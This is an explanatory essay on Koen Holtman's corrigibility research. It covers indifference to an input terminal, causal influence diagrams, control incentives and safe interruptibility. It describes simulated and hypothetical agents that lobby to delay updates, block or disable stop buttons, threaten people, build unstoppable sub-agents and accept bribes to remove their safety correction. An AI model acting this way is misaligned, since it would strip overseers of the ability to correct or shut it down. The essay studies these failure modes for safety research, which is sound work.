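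In the edited model, uploading the huge payload does not affect the reward for any later step. Making paperclips earns 10 points at the first step and uploading earns none, so the agent makes paperclips.

The agent still follows updates, because it builds a new plan at every step. If the owner changes the destination from the attic to the garden at noon, the signal she sends becomes the new *I*₀, and from then on the robot plans as if it will deliver boxes to the garden forever. This is the behaviour S1 describes. Holtman states that the new agent's compute core produces exactly the same behaviour as that of the older agent, which uses a balancing term. He considers the older construction more opaque because its balancing term also implies imaginary futures, such as one in which the previous payload stays in force, but they are hidden inside the values *V*(*p*, *s*) and *V*(*i*, *s*).

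### Reading indifference off the diagram

Holtman defines indifference for any variable in a planning model. The agent is indifferent to a variable if replacing the process that determines the variable with any other process would not change the expected total reward.

A simple test makes it unnecessary to try every replacement. A variable is on a *path to value* if arrows lead from one of the agent's decisions, through the variable, to a reward. If a decision can influence the variable but the variable is not on a path to value, the agent is indifferent to it. In the edited model, arrows still lead from the agent's actions to *I*₁ and *I*₂, but none lead from these signals to a reward.

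The condition that a decision can influence the variable is necessary. Rain might slow the robot's deliveries, but the robot can't affect the weather. Rain is therefore not on a path from a decision to a reward, even though replacing a dry day with a wet one would change the expected total reward.

The test suggests a general method for making an agent indifferent to a variable. The designer draws the planning model, finds every path to value through that variable, and deletes or redirects enough arrows to break them all. Deleting every reward would always work, but the agent would have no reason to do its job, so the designer must choose edits that leave its behaviour useful. For an emergency stop button, Holtman leaves the stopping mechanism out of the planning model. The real agent stops when someone presses the button, but the agent in the planning model can keep working, so it has no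 direct reason to prevent the press.

### Control incentives and the value of control

Holtman's diagrams are a version of causal influence diagrams, which other researchers use to study what an agent has a reason to influence. He describes S2 as mathematically close to two properties from that research, "zero value of control" and "no control incentive".

A variable has a positive value of control if the agent could earn more if it were allowed to choose how the variable is determined, whether or not it can actually influence the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it has no way to do so. The paper therefore defines a narrower concept, the control incentive, which counts only what the agent can achieve through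 its own decision.

Their definition asks what would happen if one variable responded to a different decision while everything else responded to the real one. Let *U* be the agent's total reward, and let *U*(*X*_*d*) be the total it would get if the variable *X* took the value it would have had under another decision *d*. There is a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that can arise and some decision *d* for which

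E[*U*(*X*_*d*)] ≠ E[*U*].

Counting only the sixth step and the next, without a discount, the baseline agent in the car factory with *L* = 1 does best by lobbying, which earns 18 + 20 = 38 points. If it lobbied but the update arrived as if it had built ten cars instead, it would earn 18 + 10 = 28 points. Because these totals differ, the agent has a control incentive on the timing of the update. In Holtman's edited model, the agent does best by building ten cars at both steps, which earns 40 points. It would still earn 40 if the signal behaved as if it had lobbied, so it has no control incentive.

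Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, renamed this concept the instrumental control incentive and proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on *X* exactly when it contains a path from the decision through *X* to a reward. The path is necessary because without it, either the decision can't affect *X* or *X* can't affect any reward. In both cases, changing *X* to the value it would have had under another decision doesn't change the total reward.

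If the diagram does contain a path, the theorem guarantees only that *some* set of numbers consistent with the diagram creates an incentive. With other numbers the effects may cancel out, as they do in the agent with the balancing term. Holtman drew a causal influence diagram of that agent in 2020, with a path from the agent's action through the terminal to the reward, and found that the same diagram described the baseline agent perfectly. The balancing term removes the incentive through arithmetic, which the arrows do not show. Editing the planning model removes the path, so anyone who trusts the diagram can see, without calculating any values, that there is no incentive.

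Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts it chooses can change a user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so it has an incentive to influence those opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Like Holtman's edit, this makes the reward depend on something the agent's decision can't change. But the incentive could return if the model also learned how earlier posts had changed people's opinions.

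These results depend on the diagram being right and, as Everitt and colleagues note, don't measure how strong an incentive is. They also don't cover side effects. An agent may always affect a variable in the same way even if it gains nothing from doing so. For example, a robot's shortest route to the boxes might happen to block the panel.

### Freezing the signal or predicting it

Holtman's edit makes the agent plan as if the current signal will never change. A designer can also remove the same incentive while letting the agent expect an update. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general method for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent evaluates each action as if these parts will develop the way they would have under a fixed default action.

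In the car factory, the default action could be to build ten petrol cars. The agent would then plan for an update after the sixth step, because that is when the update would arrive without lobbying. Lobbying would not postpone the update in the plan, so it would waste a car. But the agent could prepare the machines for electric cars in time, which an agent that expects to build petrol cars forever has no reason to do.

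The drawback is that someone has to choose the default action and work out what would have happened under it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the effects their method requires, so the designer needs assumptions about how the world works. Freezing the current signal avoids this problem because the agent can read that signal directly from the terminal.

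*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares two similar approaches for an agent that may receive an order to shut down. With *utility indifference*, the family of methods that includes the balancing term, the agent plans its early actions as if the order will not come. With *causal indifference*, the agent plans both for receiving the order and for not receiving it, and gives each possibility a fixed weight that its actions can't change. Both approaches remove the incentive to influence the order, but only causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to stay able to obey it, for example by not building a helper robot that would keep working after the shutdown.

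## The indifferent agent as a learner

The agent that never lobbied in the car factory knew exactly how its world worked. The proofs of S1 and S2 also assume that the agent plans with the true rule for how the world responds. A household robot has only a learned model, which it needs to calculate its compensation for an update. If the model is wrong, the compensation will be wrong too. Holtman splits the learned model into two parts and keeps the terminal's signal out of one of them, so that indifference doesn't need as much experience as sparing the vase does.

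### Two predictors

At each step, the compute core receives the current signal *i*, the previous signal *p* and a set of sensor readings. It uses the readings to update *X*, its estimate of everything else in the world. Holtman describes *X* as a collection of labelled quantities, such as the position of a gripper or the latest count of finished cars, with a probability for each possible value. The payload reward function scores changes in *X*, because the core has no direct access to the real state *x*.

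The agent learns two functions from its records:

- *P*ᵢ(*i*′ | *i*, *p*, *X*, *a*) predicts the terminal's next signal after action *a*;
- *P*ₓ(*X*′ | *X*, *a*) predicts the rest of the world after action *a*.

To find the probability of a complete next state, the agent multiplies the two predictions if *p*′ = *i*, and otherwise uses zero. The zero makes C1 true in the learned model, because a state with the wrong record of the previous signal can't occur there. C2 is true because *P*ₓ doesn't take the signal as an input, so changing the signal can't change its output. Both conditions hold whatever the learning algorithm puts inside the two functions, because they depend only on the functions' inputs and how the agent combines their outputs. Holtman requires only that the algorithm finish its calculations with finite time and memory.

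The real house may still break the conditions. For example, the lamp turns red whenever the stored payload rewards deliveries to the garden. The robot can see the lamp, but *P*ₓ has to predict its colour without using the stored signal, so the robot may predict it badly. Its choices still satisfy S2, and they would stay the same if a faulty terminal scrambled *p*. Holtman suspects that such faults could make some learning systems predict less well, and so make the agent less safe in ways that S2 doesn't cover.

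### The first step

Both training sets may be empty when the agent is switched on. Holtman allows the two predictors to start as random functions, or with any prior knowledge the designers have. Suppose they are random and give the following numbers in every state. The first two rows come from *P*ₓ and the last from *P*ᵢ.

| Prediction | Carry a box | Question the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A box reaches the attic | 50% | 40% |
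| A box reaches the garden | 10% | 10% |
| The owner's update arrives before the next step | 60% | 10% |

These numbers make no sense, because asking the owner questions doesn't move boxes. The current payload gives 10 points for a box in the attic, and the update would give 10 points for a box in the garden instead. The robot plans two steps ahead, and for simplicity it doesn't discount future points.

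If the update doesn't arrive, the best the robot can expect from the second step is 0.5 × 10, or 5 points. If it does arrive, the robot expects only 1 point from the garden payload, but the balancing term adds the difference of 4, which again makes 5. The totals are therefore

- carry a box: 5 + 5 = 10 points;
- question the owner: 4 + 5 = 9 points.

The robot carries a box. The last row of the table no longer affects its choice, which would have been the same under any other predictions about the update.

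Without the balancing term, carrying a box would be worth 5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 7.6 points, and questioning the owner would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.6. The robot would therefore question the owner to delay the update. If the two numbers in the last row were swapped, it would carry a box.

In the real house, the robot might lose far more or less than 4 points from an update. It stays indifferent anyway, because it uses the same *P*ₓ to forecast its loss and to calculate its compensation, so any error in the forecast also appears in the compensation and cancels out.

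Since every terminal predictor leads to the same action, a designer could skip learning *P*ᵢ and have the robot assume that the signal never changes. Holtman states that this gives the same behaviour. He did something similar a year later when he edited the planning model.

The original wording of S2, which compares an agent's actions in two worlds, is too easy a test for a learner at its first step. Two copies with the same initial memory, in the same world state, have no information to tell the worlds apart. If they also use the same random numbers, they will act the same way under almost any design. The test is harder if the copies have different expectations about the terminal. Only the robot with the balancing term passes this version.

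The same argument applies later in the robot's life. Suppose two copies have had identical experiences of the boxes, the rooms and the owner, but have received different signals. They will have learned the same *P*ₓ, so they will choose the same action whenever their current payloads and their estimates *X* match.

S1 needs a weaker version for a learner. The original property compares the agent with one that has perfect knowledge and maximises the current payload, and a newly switched-on robot can't match that. Holtman instead proves that the learning agent acts like another learner that has the same knowledge, looks the same number of steps ahead, and keeps the current payload permanently.

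### Random values and random actions

Q-learning, the method that Holtman doubted would satisfy S2 exactly from the start, has no separate model of the world. It keeps one number for each combination of state and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s*′, it moves the number for (*s*, *a*) towards

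*r* + γ × (the highest number for any action in *s*′).

Each number combines the points for moving boxes with the effect of whatever the terminal is likely to send, so the designer has no separate predictor of the terminal to isolate.

Adding a balancing term wouldn't solve this immediately. The term is calculated from the values of the old and new payloads, and at switch-on the table would hold random numbers for both. If the robot really loses 50 points from an update but the table puts the loss at 20, the robot still ends up 30 points worse off. Until the estimates improve, the robot could learn to favour actions that happen to keep the owner away from the panel. Holtman's learner avoids this mismatch because its planner calculates both the loss and the compensation from the same model at every step.

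Many learners also explore at random. In Holtman's version, the agent draws a number between 0 and 1 at each step and takes a random action if the number is no higher than a threshold *G*(*t*), which usually falls over time. If a robot explores on 5 per cent of its steps and has 20 possible actions, it will take any particular action at random, such as closing the kitchen door in front of its owner, about once in 400 steps.

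S2 still holds if the two copies draw the same pseudo-random numbers, because the threshold doesn't depend on what the terminal is about to send. The learner's version of S1 also still holds if the agent with the permanent payload explores at the same moments. The owner still finds the door closed. Holtman regards safe exploration in the real world as a largely open problem and doesn't try to solve it.

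### Properties that hold only in the limit

Researchers have also proved that some learners eventually ignore human intervention. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns it nothing. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

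Orseau and Armstrong remove this bias partly by changing how an interruption works. Pressing the button temporarily replaces the robot's policy with another, such as "go back inside", so in the learner's data it looks as if the robot itself chose to go in. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy eventually approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, even if the interruptions bias what it learns along the way.

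Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning can meet this definition. Its update rule uses the highest estimated value of any action in the next state, even if the robot takes a different action. If someone sends the robot back inside, it still bases the value of being outside on the box it could have carried. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the estimated value of the action the robot takes next, so the interruptions lower its estimate for going outside. They also show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

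The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presents the result as a new approach to corrigibility. A corrigible agent doesn't resist when authorised people try to correct it or switch it off.

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the robot can get from every state to every other, which is false in a house where it can break a vase and nobody can undo the damage. The proof also assumes that the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, including shoving the vase.

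To leave room for this exploration, the button must sometimes fail. One of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong allow has a press take effect with probability 1 − *c*/log *t* at step *t*. With *c* set to 1, the robot ignores about 14 per cent of presses at step 1,000 and 7 per cent at step 1,000,000. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable, but the proof doesn't cover a button that always works from the start. (Holtman describes the theorem as requiring interventions to become rarer until they stop. It has no such condition, and people can go on interrupting forever.)

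Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other ways of overriding an agent's actions. They found that learning algorithms differ in what they eventually do about it:

- Q-learning ignores the overrides.
- Sarsa comes in two versions. One ignores the overrides, and the other can learn to avoid states where overrides will cost it reward.
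- Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep what earns the most, can also learn to avoid those states, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. They may even learn to make a policy look harmless to someone inspecting it.

A robot that learns to ignore a supervisor's overrides will also fail to avoid damage to its own motors, because the mathematics treats both in the same way.

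These results describe the behaviour a learner eventually reaches, and a robot could obstruct its supervisor many times before then. Holtman's S2 already applies at the first step, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will ever become good at its job. He expects his learner to also approach the behaviour of a perfectly informed agent under suitable conditions, but he doesn't prove this.

### Is the comparison fair?

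Holtman contrasted S2 with the claim that a robot never breaks a vase. But "this robot's reward function includes a penalty for a broken vase" is also an internal property. An engineer can confirm it by reading the code, and it is true when the robot is switched on, no matter how little the robot has learned. The table shows both cases.

| | True of the decision procedure at switch-on | Outcome that people want |
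|---|---|---|
| Vase | Predicting a breakage lowers a plan's score | The vase stays whole |
| Terminal | Predicting a different signal leaves a plan's score unchanged | The robot manipulates nobody |

Holtman compared the terminal's entry in the first column with the vase's entry in the second. Comparing the two entries within either column leads to a different conclusion. Both entries in the first column hold from the first step, and neither guarantees the outcome beside it.

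For the vase, the failure is familiar: the penalty has no effect if the random *P*ₓ gives a zero chance of a breakage.

S2 can similarly fail to protect the owner. Suppose the random *P*ₓ had given a 70 per cent chance, instead of 40, that questioning the owner gets a box into the attic. Questioning her would then be worth 7 + 7 = 14 points, and carrying a box 5 + 7 = 12. The robot would stop her on her way to the panel to ask about the boxes, making her update late. S2 would still hold, because the robot would have stopped her whatever it predicted about the terminal.

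A bad model can do more harm than these examples suggest, because the robot searches for the plan with the highest score. If it compares 1,000 plans whose predicted results contain random errors, it will often choose one whose predicted score is far too high. Holtman warned in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that a powerful agent with an imperfect model will exploit such errors unless it lowers the scores of plans with uncertain results. This is one reason to train the robot in a simulator first and then copy its memory into the physical machine. Holtman expects this approach to be typical. S2 holds both before and after the transfer.

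S2 keeps one advantage over the vase penalty in the fairer comparison. The robot never gains anything from a different signal in itself, so no prediction can restore the motive that S2 removes, whereas a wrong prediction can cancel the vase penalty.

As the indifferent robot learns that asking questions doesn't deliver boxes, it will go back to carrying boxes. It will then get in the owner's way less, except where doing so helps with the boxes. A robot without the balancing term will learn that questions postpone the update, so it will ask more of them and get in the owner's way more.

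### A person or a rock

A dispute in 2021 was about a similar gap between what a proof covers and what people want from it. The abstract of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, which first appeared in 2019, presents a safety layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, commented on the paper in an online discussion before looking at it. He called its claims very large and said he would be very surprised if the paper fulfilled them. Alex Turner, a researcher known for his work on power-seeking in AI, agreed after reading about six pages.

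Turner thought the paper used "corrigible" for an agent with certain formal properties, which might match corrigible behaviour only in some situations. He considered indifference to a button necessary for real corrigibility but not sufficient. He also doubted that anyone knows how to pick out a particular event reliably in an advanced agent's model of the world. If the off switch is a channel that carries a 0 or a 1 at each step, he asked, how could an agent distinguish humans pressing the button from a rock falling on it?

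Holtman answered that in his design any press stops the agent, whatever caused it. He didn't trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in every possible emergency, so he preferred to accept an occasional accidental stop. He added that today's AI systems routinely pick out simple signals such as stop buttons.

This reply deals with the rock as far as S2 is concerned. The learner reads *i* directly from the terminal and doesn't need information about its source. Under S2, its choices don't depend on who or what controls the signal, even if that is a rock. The drawback is that the robot gives a mistaken signal the same authority as a deliberate one. If a child leans on the kitchen panel and selects the garden, the boxes go to the garden. Preventing that should be left to a lock or a password on the panel.

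Turner's question is harder to answer for the payload. To reward deliveries to the attic, someone has to connect the words "box" and "attic" to quantities in *X*, and `vase_is_broken` depends on the same kind of connection. Holtman's design assumes that *X* has suitable labels, and the 2019 paper assumes that functions such as a car counter correctly measure what their names suggest. If a neural network develops its own internal description of the house, that description may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a box in the attic. The robot would be just as indifferent to updates, but it might work towards something that nobody asked for.

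Holtman proposed thoroughly testing models that people can't interpret, and then keeping the agent's surroundings similar to those in the tests. Turner objected that people might not survive such tests on an AGI, and asked whether keeping the surroundings similar meant pausing the world forever. Holtman replied with the example of a paperclip factory, where the task is to keep the agent in and disruptive people and radically new technologies out. He suggested physical barriers, overseers with a kill switch and automatic safety interlocks, but accepted that none of these was certain to work. The plan is reasonable for a factory but harder to apply in a home, where the surroundings keep changing as guests visit, children grow and new objects arrive every week.

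Holtman conceded that Turner's reading of "corrigible" was broadly correct, and explained that the paper uses the word as shorthand for six formal properties, five of which come from the 2015 paper that introduced the term to AI safety. The abstract also limits the proofs to "non-hostile universes". In one of the paper's examples of a hostile universe, no agent can be corrigible because an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring. Holtman said his techniques leave a low but non-zero risk of failure.

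Yudkowsky and Turner were therefore right to be wary of the abstract if "corrigibility" has its everyday meaning, but neither identified an error in the proofs. The 2019 proofs also concern agents that predict their world perfectly. For learners, the paper says only that the safety layer would improve safety if the learned model met some unspecified constraints. The 2020 paper introduced the two separate predictors.

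## What the indifferent agent can still do

An agent that satisfies S2 gains nothing from a different signal at its input terminal. It may still lobby the people who use the terminal, block their access to it, or take it apart if it has some other reason to.

### Lobbying to prevent an imagined attack

Holtman found one such reason in a second version of the car factory, where the people also watch what happens after they send the update. If the factory keeps building petrol cars for three more steps and the terminal has no effect, they conclude that something is broken and attack the factory. The attack permanently disables the machinery for petrol cars but leaves the machinery for electric cars intact. Each time the agent lobbies, it can delay the update or the attack by *L* steps.

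The attack never happens in the real run, because the agent switches to electric cars as soon as the update arrives, but it still affects the agent's decisions through the balancing term. To calculate its compensation for the update, the agent simulates a future in which it ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars. In this simulation the people attack, and from then on the agent earns 10 points per step from electric cars instead of 20 from petrol cars. The sooner the people use the terminal, the sooner the simulated attack comes, so the agent has a reason to delay them.

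In the simulations, the agent lobbied when *L* was between 0.4 and 0.8, but not when it was 0.3 or less, or 1 or more. Weak lobbying barely delays the imagined loss, so it isn't worth a petrol car. The simulation's rules also explain why the agent doesn't lobby when its lobbying would be strong.

Suppose *L* is 0.8 and the update arrives on time, after step 6. In the imagined future, the agent can then lobby at every step, gaining 0.8 of a step each time. This stretches the people's patience from three steps to 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15, so the attack comes after step 21. The factory runs for 25 steps, which leaves four steps without petrol cars. If the agent starts lobbying at step 6 instead, the update moves to step 10 and the imagined attack to step 25, when it no longer matters. The real agent therefore lobbies from step 6, and the people get their electric cars four steps late.

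If *L* is 1 or more, each step of lobbying delays the attack by at least one step, so the agent in the imagined future can wait until after the update and then hold off the attack for the rest of the run. Lobbying earlier would only mean giving up a car sooner, when discounting gives it more weight.

Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer works better for the more powerful agents in this test. But the result depends on people still responding to lobbying after they decide the factory is faulty. If they stopped listening at that point, the agent could delay the attack only by delaying the update, and even a very strong lobbyist would have a reason to start early. Holtman was looking for ways to reduce the remaining incentive, but doubted that it could be removed completely in every real case.

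S2 is true throughout. If dice controlled the terminal's signal but the people still used the panel and then watched the factory, the agent would lobby in the same way. It lobbies because of what the people will do to its machinery, and the people are part of the rest of the world state.

### Planning as if nothing will change

S1 causes a different problem by making the agent plan as if its current payload will last forever. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness, and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar panel subsidies until the day the policy changes, even though its staff know the subsidies don't work. This keeps control with the people who set the policy, but it can be wasteful.

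In one simulation, the agent can stop production for a single step to build extra machinery, which raises its output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. It loses 20 points by doing this and gains 12 more at every later step, so it would recover the loss in two steps if the petrol payload stayed in force. When the opportunity comes at step 6, just before the update, the agent builds the machinery but never uses it. A baseline agent with weak lobbying power, which takes the update into account, doesn't invest at that point.

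The agent can also turn down machinery that it will soon need. In a 2019 simulation, Holtman offered it an improvement at step 3 that would raise its output of electric cars from 10 per step to 20. The agent refused, although it would be building only electric cars from step 7 on. Under the petrol payload, 20 electric cars are worth the same 20 points as 10 petrol cars, so the agent gained nothing from the improvement.

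Skipping maintenance can do more lasting damage. In another of the 2020 simulations, the machinery for electric cars breaks beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stops production at step 3 to service it. The agent skips the service, accepts the update after step 6, builds electric cars until the machinery breaks, and then does nothing for the rest of the run. In the 2019 version, preventing the damage would mean making only one fewer petrol car, and the agent still doesn't do it. The same problem could leave an agent without the equipment it needs to shut down safely.

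Holtman fixes this by adding a penalty to the petrol payload. At each step, the agent calculates the total it could expect if it had the electric payload from then on, and loses 10,000 points if this total is below 5. A working production line earns 10 points from electric cars in a single step, so the penalty applies only if the agent has lost the ability to build them. The agent plans as if the petrol payload will last forever, but that payload now includes the penalty, so the agent services the machinery at step 3.

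This works in the simulation because the agent knows that the machinery will break. A newly switched-on learner might not know that machines wear out, and would then skip servicing them despite the penalty. The penalty also protects only the ability to build electric cars, so if people later want paperclips, the agent may already have scrapped the machines that could make them, unless the designers also included paperclips in the penalty.

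### Taking the terminal apart

S2 doesn't cover the panel on the kitchen wall, which contains screws, wires and a screen that a robot could use for repairs. A robot that is indifferent to the next signal could still take the panel apart to fix its gripper, leaving the owner unable to send one. Holtman credits this concern to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015).

A very small benefit can be enough. In Holtman's 2019 simulations, the agent could press its own stop button at step 3 or disable it completely. If doing so reduced that step's production by 1 per cent, it left the button alone. If production stayed the same, it had no preference. If production rose by 1 per cent, it pressed the button or disabled it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* makes the same point about a simple form of indifference: *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes an agent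 that accepts shutdown when avoiding the button has a slight cost, but might reuse the button's hardware for a slight benefit. (CIRL is a method in which an AI system learns a person's goals by observing that person.)

Designers can therefore try to ensure that the agent always loses more than it gains by interfering with the terminal. In 2021, Holtman suggested placing the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping a steady supply of spare parts and scrap metal nearer. In his 2019 design for a stop button, a remote centre keeps sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and the agent stops if the messages stop. Smashing the receiver would therefore stop the agent. To disable the button, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or stealing the key.

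These arrangements can influence a learner's choices only if it knows about them. If the household robot hasn't found the box of spare screws in the garage, it may treat the panel as the easiest source of screws in the house. Designers can reduce this risk by making the spare parts easy for the robot to find and recognise.

### Building a second agent

An agent that accepts a stop order can still build another agent that doesn't. Holtman tested this by letting the factory agent build a second production line, run by a sub-agent that makes only petrol cars. The factory agent could choose a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that ignores it, at the same price. The indifferent agent had no preference, because it plans as if the petrol payload will last forever and so never expects to use the stop signal.

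After the 10,000-point penalty was added, the agent chose the sub-agent that could be stopped. Under the later payload, a line that keeps making ten petrol cars loses 20 points per step, while the main line can earn only 10 from electric cars, so the expected total would fall below 5 and trigger the penalty. But the penalty wouldn't prevent an unstoppable sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because the payload counts finished cars.

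Holtman also tried reducing the balancing term to 90 per cent of its normal size. The agent then took some account of what would happen after the button press, so it avoided the unstoppable sub-agent, but it also regained a weak incentive to lobby.

A general rule against unstoppable sub-agents would need definitions of "sub-agent" and "stop". Holtman imagines a hobby club that the agent starts and subsidises, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. When someone presses the stop button, the agent can stop paying the subsidy, but it is unclear whether the agent should also disband the club or prevent its members from starting another with their own money.

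He expects most advanced agents to prefer sub-agents they can control, because they can't be sure what they will need done later. He also suggests that society could make components with a built-in stop function cheaper than those without. In 2019, he counted the agent as meeting the sub-agent requirement in *Corrigibility* on the assumption that this preference for control would be enough. The proof therefore doesn't establish that part of the result, which is an expectation about agents in general. A year later, he noted that building an unstoppable sub-agent can be a winning move in some competitive situations, and described the mathematical problem as still largely open.

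Carey and Everitt found a similar limit using a different argument. They prove that utility indifference can keep an agent obedient to a shutdown order, but the proof assumes that the agent will still be able to shut down itself and any sub-agents, whatever it did earlier. They also give an example in which a utility-indifferent agent doesn't follow the order.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements from *Corrigibility* in every world of a certain class. These worlds include actions for shutting the agent down, rewiring and causing a catastrophe. It proposes using separate reward functions in a strict order of priority instead, so that the safety functions rule out actions before the agent considers its task. Holtman's proofs are compatible with this result because they cover only worlds that meet his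 conditions.

### Threatening people

In 2021, Holtman described a planner with three safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine automatically under certain conditions. The agent stops if

- someone presses its stop button;
- it has run for longer than a set time;
- its power exceeds a set limit.

The time limit matters if the people who oversee the agent become unable to act. The power limit guards against an intelligence explosion, in which the agent's abilities grow too quickly for people to respond. Holtman measures power by the total discounted reward the agent expects to earn, whether through intelligence, money or other resources.

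As with the stop button described earlier, the designer leaves all three interlocks out of the model the agent uses for planning, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent a press.

The agent may still have an indirect reason to block the button. Suppose its reward depends on how many paperclips it makes, and it considers threatening to kill people unless they help. The people in its model behave like real people and believe that the button works, so they may try to press it instead of giving in to the threat. If the agent blocks the way to the button first, they are more likely to make paperclips. The agent would therefore block the real button, and the real people would lose a working means of stopping it.

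Holtman considers what happens if people try to reach the button in time. If the agent predicts that they will always succeed, blocking the button has no value. If it predicts a good chance of getting there first, the threat may become its best plan. If the plan's expected reward exceeds the power limit, the agent stops before it takes the first step. For example, suppose honest production is worth 250,000 points and the limit is 300,000. A threat worth 400,000 points would trigger the interlock, but one worth 280,000 would not, and the agent would still prefer it to honest production.

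The input terminal agent has the same weakness, because S2 doesn't cover people's physical access to the terminal. The power limit doesn't solve the sub-agent problem either. It applies to the combined power of the agent and its sub-agents, and might stop the agent before it finishes building one. But if their expected reward exceeds the limit only after a sub-agent has started running, the interlock stops the main agent and leaves the sub-agent running.

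Engineers who can read and edit the agent's model could give the people in it powerful weapons, so that the agent expects to lose a fight. Holtman warns that this could make the input terminal agent more dangerous. As in the second car factory, the agent imagines people attacking it after it ignores an update, and better weapons could make that attack more damaging. He thinks it is easier to remove some of the people's real weapons from the model, so that the agent doesn't prepare for them. The stop button already works like this, because its effect on the agent is missing from the plan.

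An agent can also put pressure on people without threatening them. Designers may want to penalise unpredictable results, for instance to discourage a factory from making risky investments. Holtman notes that such a penalty would also give the agent a reason to make the people around it more predictable. S2 protects people's use of the terminal from this pressure, but not the rest of their lives. A household robot might discourage visitors because their shoes in the hall make delivery times harder to predict. If the pressure becomes incompatible with people's freedom or dignity, they can use the terminal to change the penalty.

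### Damage to the core

The proofs of S1 and S2 assume that no event in the world can alter the compute core. Holtman calls the core a Platonic entity, a mathematical object outside the world state. A real core is a physical machine, and the proofs no longer apply to it if it loses power or someone damages it.

Backup batteries can keep the core and its most important sensors running long enough for a safe shutdown. Protecting the core from the agent is harder. In the agent's model, its actions follow its plan regardless of what happens to the hardware that computes the plan. Holtman points out that such an agent would be mostly indifferent to the parts between the core's inputs and outputs, and might crash the core by pushing those parts aside to reach the input registers.

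Outsiders could also bribe the agent to change itself. In one of the 2019 simulations, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the correction that makes it indifferent to its stop button. Holtman's agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then started lobbying to delay the button press. When he added a penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. The extra 5,000 cars, at 2 points each, offset the penalty. With a larger penalty, a bribe would have to be larger, but blackmail would be easier. An attacker could threaten to change the reward function unless the agent handed over two cars, and the agent would comply even if the threat was not very credible.

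The alarm and the break-in penalty are meant to keep the agent away from its core. S2 contains no world predicate, but whether a real agent stays indifferent now depends on the world predicate that triggers this penalty, and on correct predictions about it. In the story of the robot with pink polka dots, a wrong prediction about the alarm was enough to end the robot's indifference.

Random exploration can damage the core even if the agent has no plan to break in, because the design suspends exploration only after the alarm detects a breach. By then, a random movement may already have sent a robot into the safety zone.

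Holtman's comparison between S2 and the vase is still correct for the first step, because the core is intact when the robot is switched on and the robot is therefore indifferent at that point. Keeping the core intact afterwards is the same kind of safety property as keeping the vase whole. A learner can't guarantee it from the start, although walls and an alarm make the core easier to protect.

### What sensors could add

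World predicates could catch some of these harms, but each has gaps.

| Harm | What a sensor could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Whether the agent contacts the people who decide on updates | Lobbying through someone else |
| Skipped maintenance | Whether the machinery for the next task still works | Machinery for a task nobody has thought of |
| Dismantling the terminal | Whether the terminal answers a test message | A working terminal behind a locked door |
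| Unstoppable sub-agents | Whether every known machine obeys a test stop | A machine that nobody knows about |
| Threats | Whether the way to the stop button is clear | A threat by telephone |
| Damage to the core | Whether anything has entered the safety zone | A fault that starts inside the core |

A penalty based on any of these checks would also depend on the agent predicting the sensor's reading correctly. Checks that alert people or stop the agent directly don't depend on that prediction, though they may come too late.

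Some harms fall outside both kinds of property. An agent can persuade people with carefully chosen true facts, pay a business to do things the agent's own machines aren't allowed to do, or make people so dependent on it that they hesitate to press the stop button. Indifference to the signal doesn't prevent these actions, and no sensor can reliably distinguish them from ordinary conversation, trade and help. A mistake in the payload can also cause harm before anyone notices it and uses the terminal.

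### Layers of protection

Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce the remaining risk to zero, because someone can always construct an unlikely story in which the agent becomes unsafe. He recommends several safety mechanisms and layers of human oversight, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail at the same time. Policymakers would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits.

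Holtman compares this to building a bridge. Engineers might keep the calculated force on every steel beam below a third of what the steel can bear. This margin covers variations in the steel, which manufacturers can measure well, and also extreme weather and dangerous oscillations, which are harder to predict. No calculation proves that a factor of three is enough, so engineers rely on what he calls a safety culture, a shared set of written and unwritten rules for making such decisions under uncertainty. These rules reflect a society's values as well as its science, and they allow more deaths per kilometre in car design than in aircraft design. He expects AGI to need safety cultures too, and expects its interactions with people to be harder to predict than the oscillations of a bridge.

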